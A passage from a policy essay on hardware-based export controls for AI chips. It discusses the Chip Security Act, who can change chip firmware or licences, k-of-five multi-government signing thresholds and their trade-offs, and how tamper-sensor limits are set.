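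Chinese officials may not find these distinctions reassuring. They can't easily check that a location-reporting chip does nothing else, and a later update could change what it does. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in US technology. If buyers switched to Chinese chips, the United States would lose the leverage it needs to enforce rules through chips.

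### Who can change the rule

A foreign owner of Nvidia chips depends on Nvidia because the chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The US government could put legal pressure on Nvidia to change that firmware. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require and could add countries to the destinations of concern. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and met two further conditions, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Foreign buyers would have no vote on these decisions, although Commerce would have to clarify how its rules fit other countries' privacy and data laws.

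With location checks alone, a country newly added to the list could lose access to future exports, but the chips it already had would keep working. If those chips needed licences to run, the issuer could shut them down. An owner would therefore want to know who could issue, change or withdraw the rule, and whether the chip contained any other way to shut the chip down.

The owner could check some of this. If the manufacturer published the firmware's source code, experts could search it for hidden functions and confirm that it compiled to the same file the manufacturer had signed. The owner could also record everything the chip sent out. Testing the silicon is much harder, because a hidden circuit might react only to one secret number. If that number were 128 bits long, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

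FlexHEG's open design and its use of processors from three manufacturers would make a back door riskier to build, but no known inspection method can rule one out. The Chip Security Act's June text would not require manufacturers to publish their designs.

Even if a chip's design is open, there is still the question of who may change its firmware later. One option is to require several parties to approve each update, much as Simmons wanted several parties to authenticate a seismic sensor's data. Suppose five governments each hold a signing key, and the chips accept an update or a licence only if *k* of them have signed it. Any *k* governments can then impose a change, and any 6 − *k* can block one. If licences expire, any 6 − *k* governments can also stop the chips by refusing to sign renewals.

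| Signatures required | Governments needed to impose an update | Governments needed to stop the chips by refusing renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to six, so requiring more signatures to guard against unwanted updates also means fewer governments are needed to shut the chips down. Requiring all five signatures would prevent any government from changing the rule alone, but it would also let any one of them shut the chips down. The choice of governments matters too, because if three of the five were close allies, requiring three signatures would not protect the other two from unwanted updates.

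The chips could use different thresholds for different decisions. If updates needed signatures from four governments and renewals needed only two, the chips would stop only if four governments refused to renew. But a government that broke the rules could then keep its chips running with the support of just one other government. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait for four signatures, while attackers might already be using the flaw.

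The settings of the tamper sensors need the same care. In the earlier example of a sensor that takes a reading every millisecond, lowering the limit from 7.6 sigma to six would give each accelerator a false alarm about every six days. If an update made that change by mistake on devices with a permanent response, it would ruin nearly all of them within a month. Designers could prevent this by fixing the limit in hardware, but then nobody could correct a limit that turned out to be wrong.
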